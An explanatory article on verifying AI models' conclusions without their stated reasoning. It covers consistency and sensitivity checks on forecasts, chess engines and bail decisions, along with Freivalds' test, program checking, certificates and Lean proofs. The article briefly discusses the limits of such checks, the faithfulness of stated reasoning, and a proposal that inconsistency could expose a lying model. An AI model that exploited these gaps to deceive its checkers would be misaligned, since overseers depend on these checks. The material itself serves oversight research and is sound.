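# Checking an AI model's conclusions by consistency and sensitivity tests instead of repeating its reasoning

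## What it means to check a conclusion without its reasoning

A checker can test an AI model's answer without reading the explanation that comes with it. Suppose a forecasting model gives a bill a 60% chance of becoming law this year. The checker then asks the same model, in a fresh session, for the chance that the bill does not become law, and again gets 60%. The two chances must add up to 100%, so at least one forecast is wrong, however sensible the reasoning behind each looked. If the bill's true chance of becoming law is 50% or more, the second forecast is at least ten percentage points too high; if it is 50% or less, the first one is.

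Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use nearly the same example: a model that gives the Democrats and the Republicans 60% each for the 2024 US presidential election. They treat the forecasts as prices in a betting market. A trader who sells a one-dollar ticket on each party at 60 cents takes in $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the trader profits whoever wins. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, still found such conflicts in a forecasting system that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and searches the news before it answers.

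The forecast in these examples is the model's *conclusion*, meaning its answer, judgment or finding, apart from any reasons it gives. The *stated reasoning*, or chain of thought, is the text the model writes before or alongside the conclusion. A person can catch the 60/60 conflict from the two conclusions and a rule of arithmetic, without using the stated reasoning.

### Judging an answer without an answer key

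Software testers met this difficulty long before language models existed. To test a program, they need a *test oracle*, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. If testers have an answer key, they can simply compare the program's output with it. Often they have no key, and this is called the *oracle problem*. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) illustrates it with a program that finds the shortest route through a network. A tester can confirm that every leg of the route is in the network, but if the network is large, there is no practical way to check whether a shorter route exists.

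Language models are even harder to check against a correct answer, for reasons given in *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026). Their output is open-ended, a question may have several acceptable answers, small changes of context change the output, and the same prompt can produce different text from one run to the next. Human labellers may disagree about the correct answer, and they could not label the millions of inputs that a serious test may need. Some correct answers can never be known. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of predicting that a suspect will commit another crime. Once the suspect is in jail, nobody can learn whether the prediction was right.

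To get around this problem, Chen and colleagues proposed running the program again on a related input and comparing the two outputs. In the route example, the tester swaps the start and destination. If every road runs both ways, the shortest distance must stay the same. Testers call a rule of this kind a *metamorphic relation*. Chen and colleagues' sample program has a one-line bug that overwrites the best distance found so far with the latest one instead of keeping the smaller. For one pair of points it returns 34, and on a large map no one could tell whether that number was right by looking at it. The reversed query exposes the bug without the tester having to work out the true distance. A *consistency check* applies the same idea to a model by testing whether its answers to related questions satisfy a relation that the true answers must satisfy.

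### Three kinds of check

The simplest check is to ask again. Someone who phones an insurer's helpline twice with the same question and hears two contradictory answers knows that at least one clerk is wrong, without knowing anything about insurance. Repeating a question to a language model takes little effort, but it only picks up errors that vary from one run to the next. It misses a *consistent error*, which is a wrong answer that the model gives every time. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of seven models' probability judgments, found that some models had inconsistencies that persisted after rewording, so drawing more samples would not remove them.

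Testers can go further by asking related questions whose answers have to fit together. For example, a map app should give the same walking distance from home to the station as from the station to home. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) reports that testers found a real fault in Google Maps navigation by swapping origin and destination. The 60/60 conflict is another example, as is an election case from Yuan and colleagues, in which a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote can't be smaller than the chance of winning by at least 5%. This kind of check may reveal a consistent error on one question, because the check passes only if the model's answers to the related questions are wrong in a matching way.

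One can also change the data or the assumptions and see how much the conclusion changes, which is called *sensitivity analysis*. For example, a couple who can afford a mortgage at 4% interest will want to know whether they still could at 6%. This tests how much the answer depends on the interest rate, not whether they did the arithmetic correctly. For some changes, the right response is clear. A worse criminal record shouldn't help a suspect get bail, but when Fluri and colleagues had an older OpenAI model make bail decisions, it sometimes granted bail only after they had made the suspect's record worse. For other changes, nobody knows beforehand how far the conclusion should move, as when an analyst leaves one hospital out of an estimate of a drug's effect. The test then has no passing score, and somebody has to judge from the size of the shift whether the conclusion is too fragile to use.

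Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran all three kinds of check on forecasts of daily stock returns, and their results show why one kind cannot replace another. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, the same questions five times, it gave the same answer every time to 95% of them, but its probabilities for related events were inconsistent. In an especially bad case from the study, a model gave 0.40 to one range of returns, 0.3833 to the neighbouring range, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, although the first two sum to 0.7833. Adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt ("My phone battery is at 70%, by the way") made GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistencies worse.

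### The rule behind the checks

Every check with a pass mark has the same form, which Fluri and colleagues write down in general terms. Take some inputs x₁, x₂, … and their true answers y₁, y₂, …, which nobody needs to know. A consistency rule is a pair of relations, P and Q, such that whenever P holds among the inputs, Q holds among the true answers:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

The tester picks inputs for which P holds, collects the model's answers f(x₁), f(x₂), …, and looks whether Q holds among those. Fluri and colleagues and Paleka and colleagues use rules like these for forecasts:

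| P: how the questions are related | Q: how the true answers must be related |
|---|---|
| Both ask the same thing in different words | The answers are equal |
| B is the opposite of A | The probabilities of A and B add up to 100% |
| A cannot happen unless B does (a team wins the World Cup; it survives the group stage) | The probability of A is at most that of B |
| One asks about A, one about B given A, one about A and B together | The first probability times the second equals the third |
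| Both ask for a total that can only grow, at an earlier and a later date (people who have climbed Everest) | The later total is at least as large |

A violation of Q means that at least one of the model's answers is false. If all the answers were true, each f(x) would equal its y, and Q would hold among the answers because it holds among the truths. This argument does not show which answer is false.

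Another small program from Chen and colleagues shows that a consistency test can fail even when the answer being checked is right. The program looks up a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, but a coding error makes it sometimes skip an entry. For 25, it correctly returns position 6. The tester then looks up the neighbours, 18 and 40, which should be at positions 5 and 7, and the program finds neither. The violation reveals a real fault in the program, but not an error in the original answer.

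Passing a consistency check doesn't prove that a conclusion is correct. If the model in the opening example had answered 60% and 40%, both forecasts would have passed, but the bill's true chance might still have been 5%. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and never contradicts himself. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, calls consistency checks "necessary, but not sufficient". A pass can still be weak evidence of accuracy, since both Paleka and colleagues and Andrews and Sarkar found that models with fewer conflicts among their forecasts also tend to forecast more accurately. But this is a tendency across models, so it doesn't show that any single conclusion is correct.

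### Missed errors and false alarms

A check can fail by missing an error or by raising a *false alarm*, which is a flag where the model made no error. The check's *detection rate* is the share of wrong conclusions that it flags. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer writing in Communications of the ACM, compares such checks to a bank's screening of card payments, which lets some fraud through and sometimes blocks an honest customer who is travelling. The bank could stop all fraud by blocking every payment, or avoid all false alarms by blocking none, so a detection rate means little unless one also knows how many false alarms the check raises.

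A check is *sound* if every flag is a real error, and *complete* if every error gets a flag. Fluri and colleagues use the words this way and put soundness first. They prefer rules that hold without exception, even though such rules will find fewer errors. In the software literature, Meyer uses the two words the other way round, as do Barr and colleagues. For Meyer, a sound analysis reports all errors, and a complete one reports only errors.

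How reliably a violation indicates an error depends on the rule. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must always add up to 100%, so a model that breaks this rule has made an error. A reworded question should usually get the same answer, but rewording can change the meaning, so a different answer may be correct. Terragni's group ran a large set of tests on three language models using rules for ordinary language, many of which have exceptions of this kind. The group checked 937 violations by hand and found that about 62% were real errors and the rest were false alarms.

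Even the strict rules need some tolerance in practice, because a model's forecasts vary slightly between runs. Paleka and colleagues flag forecasts only when they disagree at least as badly as 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite, which total 110%. The 60/60 pair is well over that threshold. A pair at 52% and 52% passes, although at least one of the two must be wrong.

A correct flag on a group of answers can also mislead someone who cares about only one of them. In the list example, the violation was real, but anyone who took it to mean that the answer for the position of 25 was wrong would have rejected a correct answer.

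### What the checks are for

The most ambitious hope for these checks is that they can replace reading the model's reasoning. This is most plausible for problems where verifying an answer takes far less work than finding it. Cook calls the means of verification a certificate. The hope also appeals to people who, like Fluri and colleagues, worry about models that outperform humans, since a human reader may be a poor judge of such a model's work. Checks can replace reading only if wrong conclusions nearly always break a rule that someone has thought to test.

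The opposing view is that someone must still read the steps. This view depends on stated reasoning being *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually led the model to its conclusion, at least often enough for a reader to find errors that the conclusions alone don't reveal. Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to repair conflicting forecasts and measured the repair by the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1 (lower is better). The score improved by 9.32% when the small model received the forecaster's reasoning along with the numbers, and by 2.67% without the reasoning. So the text held useful information, at least for another model. But the reasoning included evidence that the forecaster gathered from its searches, which may explain some of the gain. The experiment also doesn't show whether the reasoning was faithful.

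Terragni takes a more modest position, that such testing "will not solve this problem on its own". Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, thinks of test oracles in general as heuristics, useful tools that sometimes point to the wrong decision. On this view, a check picks out conclusions that deserve a closer look, and people weigh its result with other evidence. This works only if the other evidence catches errors that the checks miss, and if false alarms are rare enough that people keep investigating the flagged conclusions.

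Other researchers would rather train models to be consistent. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding a model during training for sets of forecasts that no one could bet against for a sure profit, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) collects earlier studies in which training reduced such inconsistencies. For this approach to succeed, training on some consistency rules must also make models follow other consistency rules better and forecast more accurately. The evidence so far is mixed. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts, without retraining it, to fit certain checks better, but the forecasts did no better on other checks and were no more accurate. Yuan and colleagues improved both consistency and accuracy, but they trained on real outcomes as well as on consistency. A model trained only for consistency could learn to say that a bill has a 60% chance of passing and a 40%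 chance of failing when it has no chance of passing.

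## Problems where a check can fully replace the reasoning

For some problems, a wrong answer has almost no chance of passing even a short test, whereas a model's forecasts can be perfectly consistent with each other and still all be wrong. If a model claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers. It makes no difference whether the model worked out the factors, guessed them or explained them with nonsense. The case for ignoring the stated reasoning is strongest for these problems, because the test limits the chance of accepting a wrong answer however the model got it. Such a test also makes an unreliable model useful. As Cook points out, an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable to someone who can identify the other 10%.

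### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Freivalds' algorithm, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Mārtiņš Freivalds, is a quick test for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a model claims that their product is C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, not 51.

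A checker could find the error by redoing the whole multiplication, but Freivalds' test takes less work. The checker flips a coin for each column of C, which gives a random list r of zeros and ones. The checker then multiplies B by r, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C times r. If C is the true product, the two sides always match. For r = (1, 1), B times r is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). But C times r is (41, 94), so C is wrong. Here are all four possible lists:

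| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

Two of the four lists expose the error, and at least half of the lists will do so for a wrong product of any size. For any wrong entry, we can sort all the lists into pairs that differ only in the place for that entry's column. Switching that place from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides, in the wrong entry's row, by exactly the size of the error. The gap therefore can't be zero for both lists in a pair, so at least one of them exposes the error.

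One random list has at most a 1/2 chance of missing a wrong product, so the chance that k independent lists all miss it is at most 2⁻ᵏ. That bound is about one in a thousand for ten lists and one in a million for twenty. If the arithmetic is exact, the test never rejects a correct product. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the test takes at most three million.

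The checker has to flip the coins after the model has given its answer. If the model had the list (1, 0) beforehand, it could put anything in the second column and still pass. The one-in-a-million figure is the chance that a wrong product passes all twenty rounds, not the chance that a product that passed is wrong. If all of a model's million products were wrong, about one might pass, and that one would certainly be wrong.

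### Questioning the program again

Freivalds' test needs only an answer from the model. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, introduced a more general method, *program checking*, in which the checker may also query the program further but doesn't look inside it. If the program is correct on every input, the checker should pass its answer, and if the answer is wrong, the checker should almost certainly flag it. A grant summary on Grantome describes the method as a compromise between proving a whole program correct, which is hard, and ordinary testing, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

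Suppose a program reports that two railway maps, which show stations as unnamed dots, represent different networks. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of the maps, redraws it with the dots shuffled at random, and uses the program to test whether the redrawn map shows the same network as the first map. If the two networks are different, a correct program will always answer correctly. If they are the same, the redrawn map doesn't reveal which one the checker copied, so the program's answer will match the coin flip only half the time. A program that was wrong to report a difference has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty rounds. The checker never has to work out which stations on one map correspond to which on the other.

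Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld extended the idea from single answers to whole programs. In *self-testing*, a checker estimates how often a program is wrong, and in *self-correction*, it uses a mostly correct program to get the right answer even on inputs where the program fails. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains that the tester and the corrector are both right with probability 1 − β, where β is a small chance of failure that the user chooses.

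The simplest version of this check works for functions that obey the rule f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). For example, a program might be meant to triple any whole number from 0 to 99 and keep only the last two digits, so 40 becomes 20. The tester picks two random numbers, such as 12 and 30, and runs the program on both and on their sum, 42. The program should return 36, 90 and 26, which fit the rule because 36 + 90 = 126 ends in 26. A program that passes nearly all such tests must agree on nearly all inputs with some function that obeys the rule.

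Suppose this program is right on almost all inputs but returns 22 for 7, where the answer should be 21. To get the correct answer, the checker picks a random number, say 40, and runs the program on 47 and 40. The program returns 41 and 20, and the difference is 21. Taken separately, each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so if the program is wrong on 5% of inputs, at most 10% of these attempts go wrong. If the checker makes three attempts and takes the majority result, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 2.8%.

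The rule f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) cannot catch every error. A program that should return x but returns 2x passes for every pair of inputs, because 2x + 2y = 2(x + y). The tester also needs one answer from outside the program, for example that f(1) must be 1. One is enough because every whole number is a sum of ones, so the rule and the value at 1 together determine all the other values. In case a program happens to be right only at 1, the tester can ask for f(41) and f(40) and subtract. The faulty program returns 82 and 80, which differ by 2 instead of 1. Language models can also give wrong answers that are consistent with one another, but one known answer rarely determines so many of the others.

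### Certificates

A program can also supply a certificate, or *witness*, that makes its answer easy to check. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 isn't prime. Cook mentions uses in optimization, equation solving and the search for prime numbers.

A certificate can even solve the shortest-route problem from Chen and colleagues. Along with the route, the program labels every place with a number. Say the roads and their lengths are as follows:

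| Road | Length | Labels at the two ends | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home–Park | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Home–School | 4 | 0 and 3 | 3 |
| Park–School | 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| School–Station | 3 | 3 and 6 | 3 |
| Park–Station | 7 | 1 and 6 | 5 |

The program's answer is that the shortest route from home to the station goes through the park and the school and has length 6. The program also labels each place with a number, 0 for home and 6 for the station. The labels at the two ends of every road differ by no more than the road's length, so no route from home to the station can be shorter than 6. The tester can check this by going through the list of roads once, without knowing how the program found the route or the labels.

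Like stated reasoning, a certificate is offered in support of an answer, but it doesn't have to be faithful to how the program found that answer. Labels that pass the test prove that the route is the shortest, even if the program found them by luck. If the labels fail, the route may still be the shortest, because the labels themselves could be wrong.

### Machine-checked proofs

Formal proofs extend this approach to nearly all of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes them as proofs broken into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. In Lean, a widely used language for such proofs, a small program called the kernel checks the steps in place of a human reviewer. A proof that passes is a certificate for the theorem, whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable model wrote it.

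Users still have to trust the kernel. Cook considers this a small risk for Rocq, a similar system, because specialists have put hundreds of PhD-years of work into it. For a false theorem to get through, the AI's proof would have to contain an error that happens to exploit an unknown bug. Users can reduce the risk further by running a proof through more than one checker, and the Lean website lists a public benchmark of independent proof checkers that opened in 2026. They also have to check that the proof contains no extra assumptions and doesn't use Lean's "sorry" keyword, which stands in for a missing proof.

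Until recently, writing formal proofs took experts so long that few mathematicians did it. Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days with a swarm of AI agents, and that experts judged the result sound. In November the start-up Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose earlier proof by mathematicians fills tens of thousands of pages. The company says it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers along the way. Human readers had presumably missed them, which supports the view that a machine check can be better than human review.

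OpenAI also used Lean for its own mathematical results. In August 2026 it announced ten, and according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model itself formalized the argument for each. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs" without giving a share. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share at 42%. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the same figure for the main results, taken from OpenAI's repository. Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third of the results. The sources may be counting different things, but by either count, more than half had no formal proof.

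The rest needed human readers, who soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release because of a single sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another fourteen, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among the proofs without Lean verification.

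### What a proof checker cannot tell

The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. For instance, someone may want a theorem about every even number greater than 2 but mistakenly add the condition that the number is less than 4. No even number lies between 2 and 4, so Lean will accept a proof of almost any claim about such numbers.

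Cook thinks proving the wrong thing is far more likely than a bug in the proof checker. He looked into formally verified collision-avoidance software while working for Amazon's drone program, and found that the proofs, even if correct, relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as that two objects fly at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude.

A person still has to read the formal statement, though this can take far less work than reading the proof. OpenAI's October release includes a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of its main result is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for cheating. But four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the collection's formal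 statements matched the original problems.

A single word can change what a statement means. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) describes the formal theorem as a "forced" breakdown, meaning that the solution breaks down while an outside force acts on the fluid. Someone who heard only that OpenAI had proved a "blowup" might assume that the solution breaks down without one.

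A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without being asked, and Lean accepted the result. The claim now had a valid proof, but the submitted proof was still wrong.

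Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m using derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean result needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in new work has to check it separately.

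A proof checker also doesn't test whether a proof credits the work it draws on. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

### Why most conclusions don't qualify

All of these guarantees require an exact definition of a right answer that captures what people want to know. Such a definition is easy to give for a matrix product or a shortest route. The checker must also know how likely a wrong answer is to fail the test. Each run of Freivalds' test has at most a one-half chance of missing an error, because the checker picks the list at random and, for every wrong product, at least half of the possible lists expose the error. Nobody has a comparable figure for questions put to a language model. If a model's forecast for a bill passes twenty consistency checks, the chance of a miss isn't 2⁻²⁰, because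 a single mistaken belief about the senators could shape all twenty answers in the same way.

A check can't fully replace the reasoning behind a forecast, such as a 60% chance that the Senate will pass a bill. No calculation available today can show whether 60% is right, and even the vote won't settle it, since a bill with a 60% chance of passing fails four times in ten. The forecaster also can't provide a certificate that proves the figure. A list of senators who have promised to vote for the bill is good evidence, but senators can change their minds.

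A diagnosis is at least already true or false, and a doctor can order a biopsy, which comes closer to testing it independently. But a biopsy can miss a tumour, and its error rate is estimated from earlier patients, who may differ from this one, whereas the error limit for Freivalds' test comes from a proof that covers every possible wrong answer.

A check can replace the reasoning behind parts of a research finding, but not all of it. If a model concludes from hospital records that a drug lowers the risk of death, a checker can recompute the death rates, and a formal proof can confirm that the statistical formula follows from its assumptions. Neither would reveal that one hospital recorded deaths late, or that doctors gave the drug mainly to healthier patients. But when a model converts a patient's weight into a dose or adds up a column of deaths, a checker can recompute the number and skip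 the explanation.

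## The case for logical consistency checks

Nobody can recompute the right answer when a model forecasts an election, evaluates a chess position or decides whether a suspect gets bail. Supporters of consistency checks point out that people can still see when several answers can't all be right. Fluri and colleagues based their 2023 study on this premise, with models that outperform humans in mind. A club player who disagrees with a grandmaster about a chess position is probably wrong. But if the grandmaster calls the same position won on Monday and lost on Tuesday, even a beginner can tell that one of the two verdicts is a mistake.

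A beginner can spot a grandmaster's conflicting evaluations of a chess position with no explanation from the grandmaster and hardly any skill at chess. The beginner only needs to know that the position didn't change. A single violation of a consistency rule proves that there is an error, but proving that a model never breaks a rule is computationally hard for most rules.

Other proposals for supervising very capable models have people and models work together to reach answers they can be confident in. Fluri and colleagues see consistency checks as a complement to these proposals, because the checks look for answers that are certainly wrong. They also suggest that the checks could expose a model that lies, assuming that true answers are easier to keep consistent than false ones, but their experiments didn't test this idea.

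### How one rule can test any number of answers

The method goes back to 1998, when testers studied failed tests and usually ignored passed ones. Chen and colleagues objected to this and suggested using each passed test to design a new one, on the assumption that the program still had a fault that the first test had missed.

Suppose a program reports that the shortest route from home to the station goes through the school and is 6 kilometres long. A tester can swap the start and destination and check that the distance stays the same, but this test can fail on a map with one-way streets. The tester can also ask for the shortest distances from home to the school and from the school to the station. These must add up to 6 kilometres, even with one-way streets, because a shortcut on either part would also shorten the whole journey. Chen and colleagues chose new tests with a likely fault in mind.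 For a program that solves systems of equations, they suggested swapping two of the equations. The solution must stay the same, but the program now processes the numbers in a different order, so a fault that did no harm the first time may change the result.

Testers can write a rule once and use it for many tests, whereas an answer key needs a correct answer for every test. A map with 1,000 places has 499,500 pairs of places, and the swap rule provides a test for each pair without anyone knowing any of the correct distances. One of Chen and colleagues' aims was to check software after its release, when it produces far too many outputs for anyone to verify, and such rules make this possible.

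Terragni's group collected 191 such rules for language tasks from earlier research and turned 36 of them into about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The models broke a rule in 18% of the tests on average, and the rate for individual rules reached 80%, although some of these violations were false alarms. Terragni advises companies to start with five to ten rules suited to their product and to rerun the tests whenever the model or the prompt changes. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 93 studies that combine the method with language models in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026). Few of the studies predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and their number grew fastest after 2024.

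In much of this work, correct answers exist but cost too much to collect. Fluri and colleagues applied the method to questions that people may be unable to answer however much they spend.

### Chess engines

Fluri and colleagues began with chess because games were almost the only field at the time in which models clearly outperformed humans. They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that scores a position from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). The engine ran 400 search steps per evaluation, which they considered enough for it to play better than any human.

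They made four changes to a position, none of which should affect its score:

- *Rotating or mirroring the board.* Direction matters in chess only for pawns and castling, so in positions without either, the board can face any way.
- *Swapping the two sides.* White gets Black's pieces and Black gets White's, with everything else kept the same.
- *Playing the only legal move.* A player with no choice can't improve or spoil the position.
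- *Playing the engine's recommended move.* The score already assumes that both players will choose their best moves, so playing the best move shouldn't change it.

Fluri and colleagues tested the first change on 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns, and the last three on 400,000 positions from a database of real games. The table shows the share of positions in which Leela's score changed by more than a given amount.

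| Change | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror the board | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Play the recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Play the only legal move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Leela was consistent most of the time, but 0.03% of 400,000 is still about 120 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. The rotation results look worst, but they are the least relevant to ordinary play because positions without pawns are rare in master games.

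More search reduces the engine's failures but does not eliminate them. When Fluri and colleagues gave Leela eight times as much search, 3,200 steps instead of 400, the number of failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. At that rate, each doubling of the search removes between 31% and 47% of the failures.

Random sampling also understated the number of severe failures. Fluri and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines positions to make the engine's contradictions larger, and ran it on the rotation check with 1,600 search steps. Random sampling found changes of more than 0.75 in 0.01% of positions. The algorithm found such changes in 0.09%, and two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. Changes of more than 0.05 were less common among the algorithm's positions than among random ones, so the gain was in severe contradictions.

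Stockfish, another leading engine, also broke all four rules, though most of its scores changed by no more than 0.25. The result of such a test depends on its settings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that Stockfish was much more consistent in tests with deeper searches, positions from real games and different versions of the engine.

Fluri and colleagues correctly conclude that nobody can trust these engines for "absolute correctness", but this is a weak conclusion, because an engine that badly contradicts itself in one position out of several thousand is still a far better guide than a human player. The check is more useful for finding the positions that the engine misjudges, which people could hardly do by studying its moves.

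### Forecasts

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, on 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants. They took 279 of the questions from an existing collection, Autocast, and created the rest for the study, partly with GPT-4's help. They asked each question several times and took the median answer. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it scored above 0.2. For an event and its opposite, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

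| Rule | Sets of questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule connects four probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of heavy rain on Saturday and a 40% chance that the village fair is cancelled. It also says that heavy rain is 90% likely if the fair is cancelled, and that cancellation is 50% likely if it rains heavily. The chance of both heavy rain and a cancelled fair is then 40% × 90% = 36% by one calculation and 50% × 50% = 25% by another. These should be equal, so at least one of the four forecasts is wrong.

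GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on the three simpler rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that complex checks could keep finding errors as models improve. But the high failure rates on Bayes' rule are partly due to the scoring. The violation score for this rule is the square root of the gap, so a gap of only 4 points reaches the 0.2 threshold, and the 11-point gap in the rain example would score 0.33.

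Random variation between runs explains only a small part of the results. When Fluri and colleagues asked a question four times in the same words, they found less than 20% as many strong violations as when they reworded it.

### Legal decisions

People often disagree about the right decision in a court case, even after hearing all the facts. Fluri and colleagues first tested a small language model trained to predict whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. They reworded one fact in each of 500 cases. When they picked the fact at random, the model changed its prediction only in cases where its predicted probability was already close to 50%. Rewording the fact the model weighted most reversed half of the predictions that there was no violation and 7% of the predictions that there was one. To find that fact, they had to look inside the model, but they didn't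 need any stated reasoning.

In the second test, on bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 real suspects and ten altered versions of each record. They changed the number of earlier crimes, or switched the current charge between a minor offence and a serious one. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model denied bail on the real record and granted it on a worse one.

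Fluri and colleagues suspect that the model was more consistent here than in forecasting because each record has only a few details, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. But a model can also apply a bad rule consistently. For example, a model that denied bail to everybody would pass this test perfectly.

### Inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

Fluri and colleagues used a different formula for each forecasting rule, so a score of 0.2 on one check may be better or worse than 0.2 on another. Paleka and colleagues replaced the formulas with a single *arbitrage measure*, the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts.

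If prices were fixed, this profit would have no limit, because a trader who makes 20 cents on every pair of tickets could sell a million pairs. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a bookmaker whose prices move as the trader bets. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q receives log(q/p) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't. The logarithms are natural, and a negative amount is a loss.

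Take the model from the beginning that gives a bill a 60% chance of becoming law and a 60% chance of not becoming law. The bettor's best plan is to move both prices to 50%. If the bill becomes law, the bettor loses on the first bet and wins on the second:

log(0.5/0.6) + log(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041

If the bill fails, the bettor wins the first bet and loses the second, and the total is the same. The guaranteed profit is therefore about 4.1 cents. In general, if a model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee is

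V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

For a = b = 0.6, each square root is about 0.490, so they add up to 0.980 and V is again about 0.041. For the consistent forecasts 0.6 and 0.4, the square roots are 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, so the profit is zero.

Paleka and colleagues' threshold for a failure is a profit of about 0.01, which is what forecasts of 50% and 60% give. The 60/60 pair gives four times that, while two forecasts of 52% give only 0.0016. Around 50%, the profit is roughly the square of the amount by which the two forecasts add up to more than 100%, so doubling that excess quadruples the profit.

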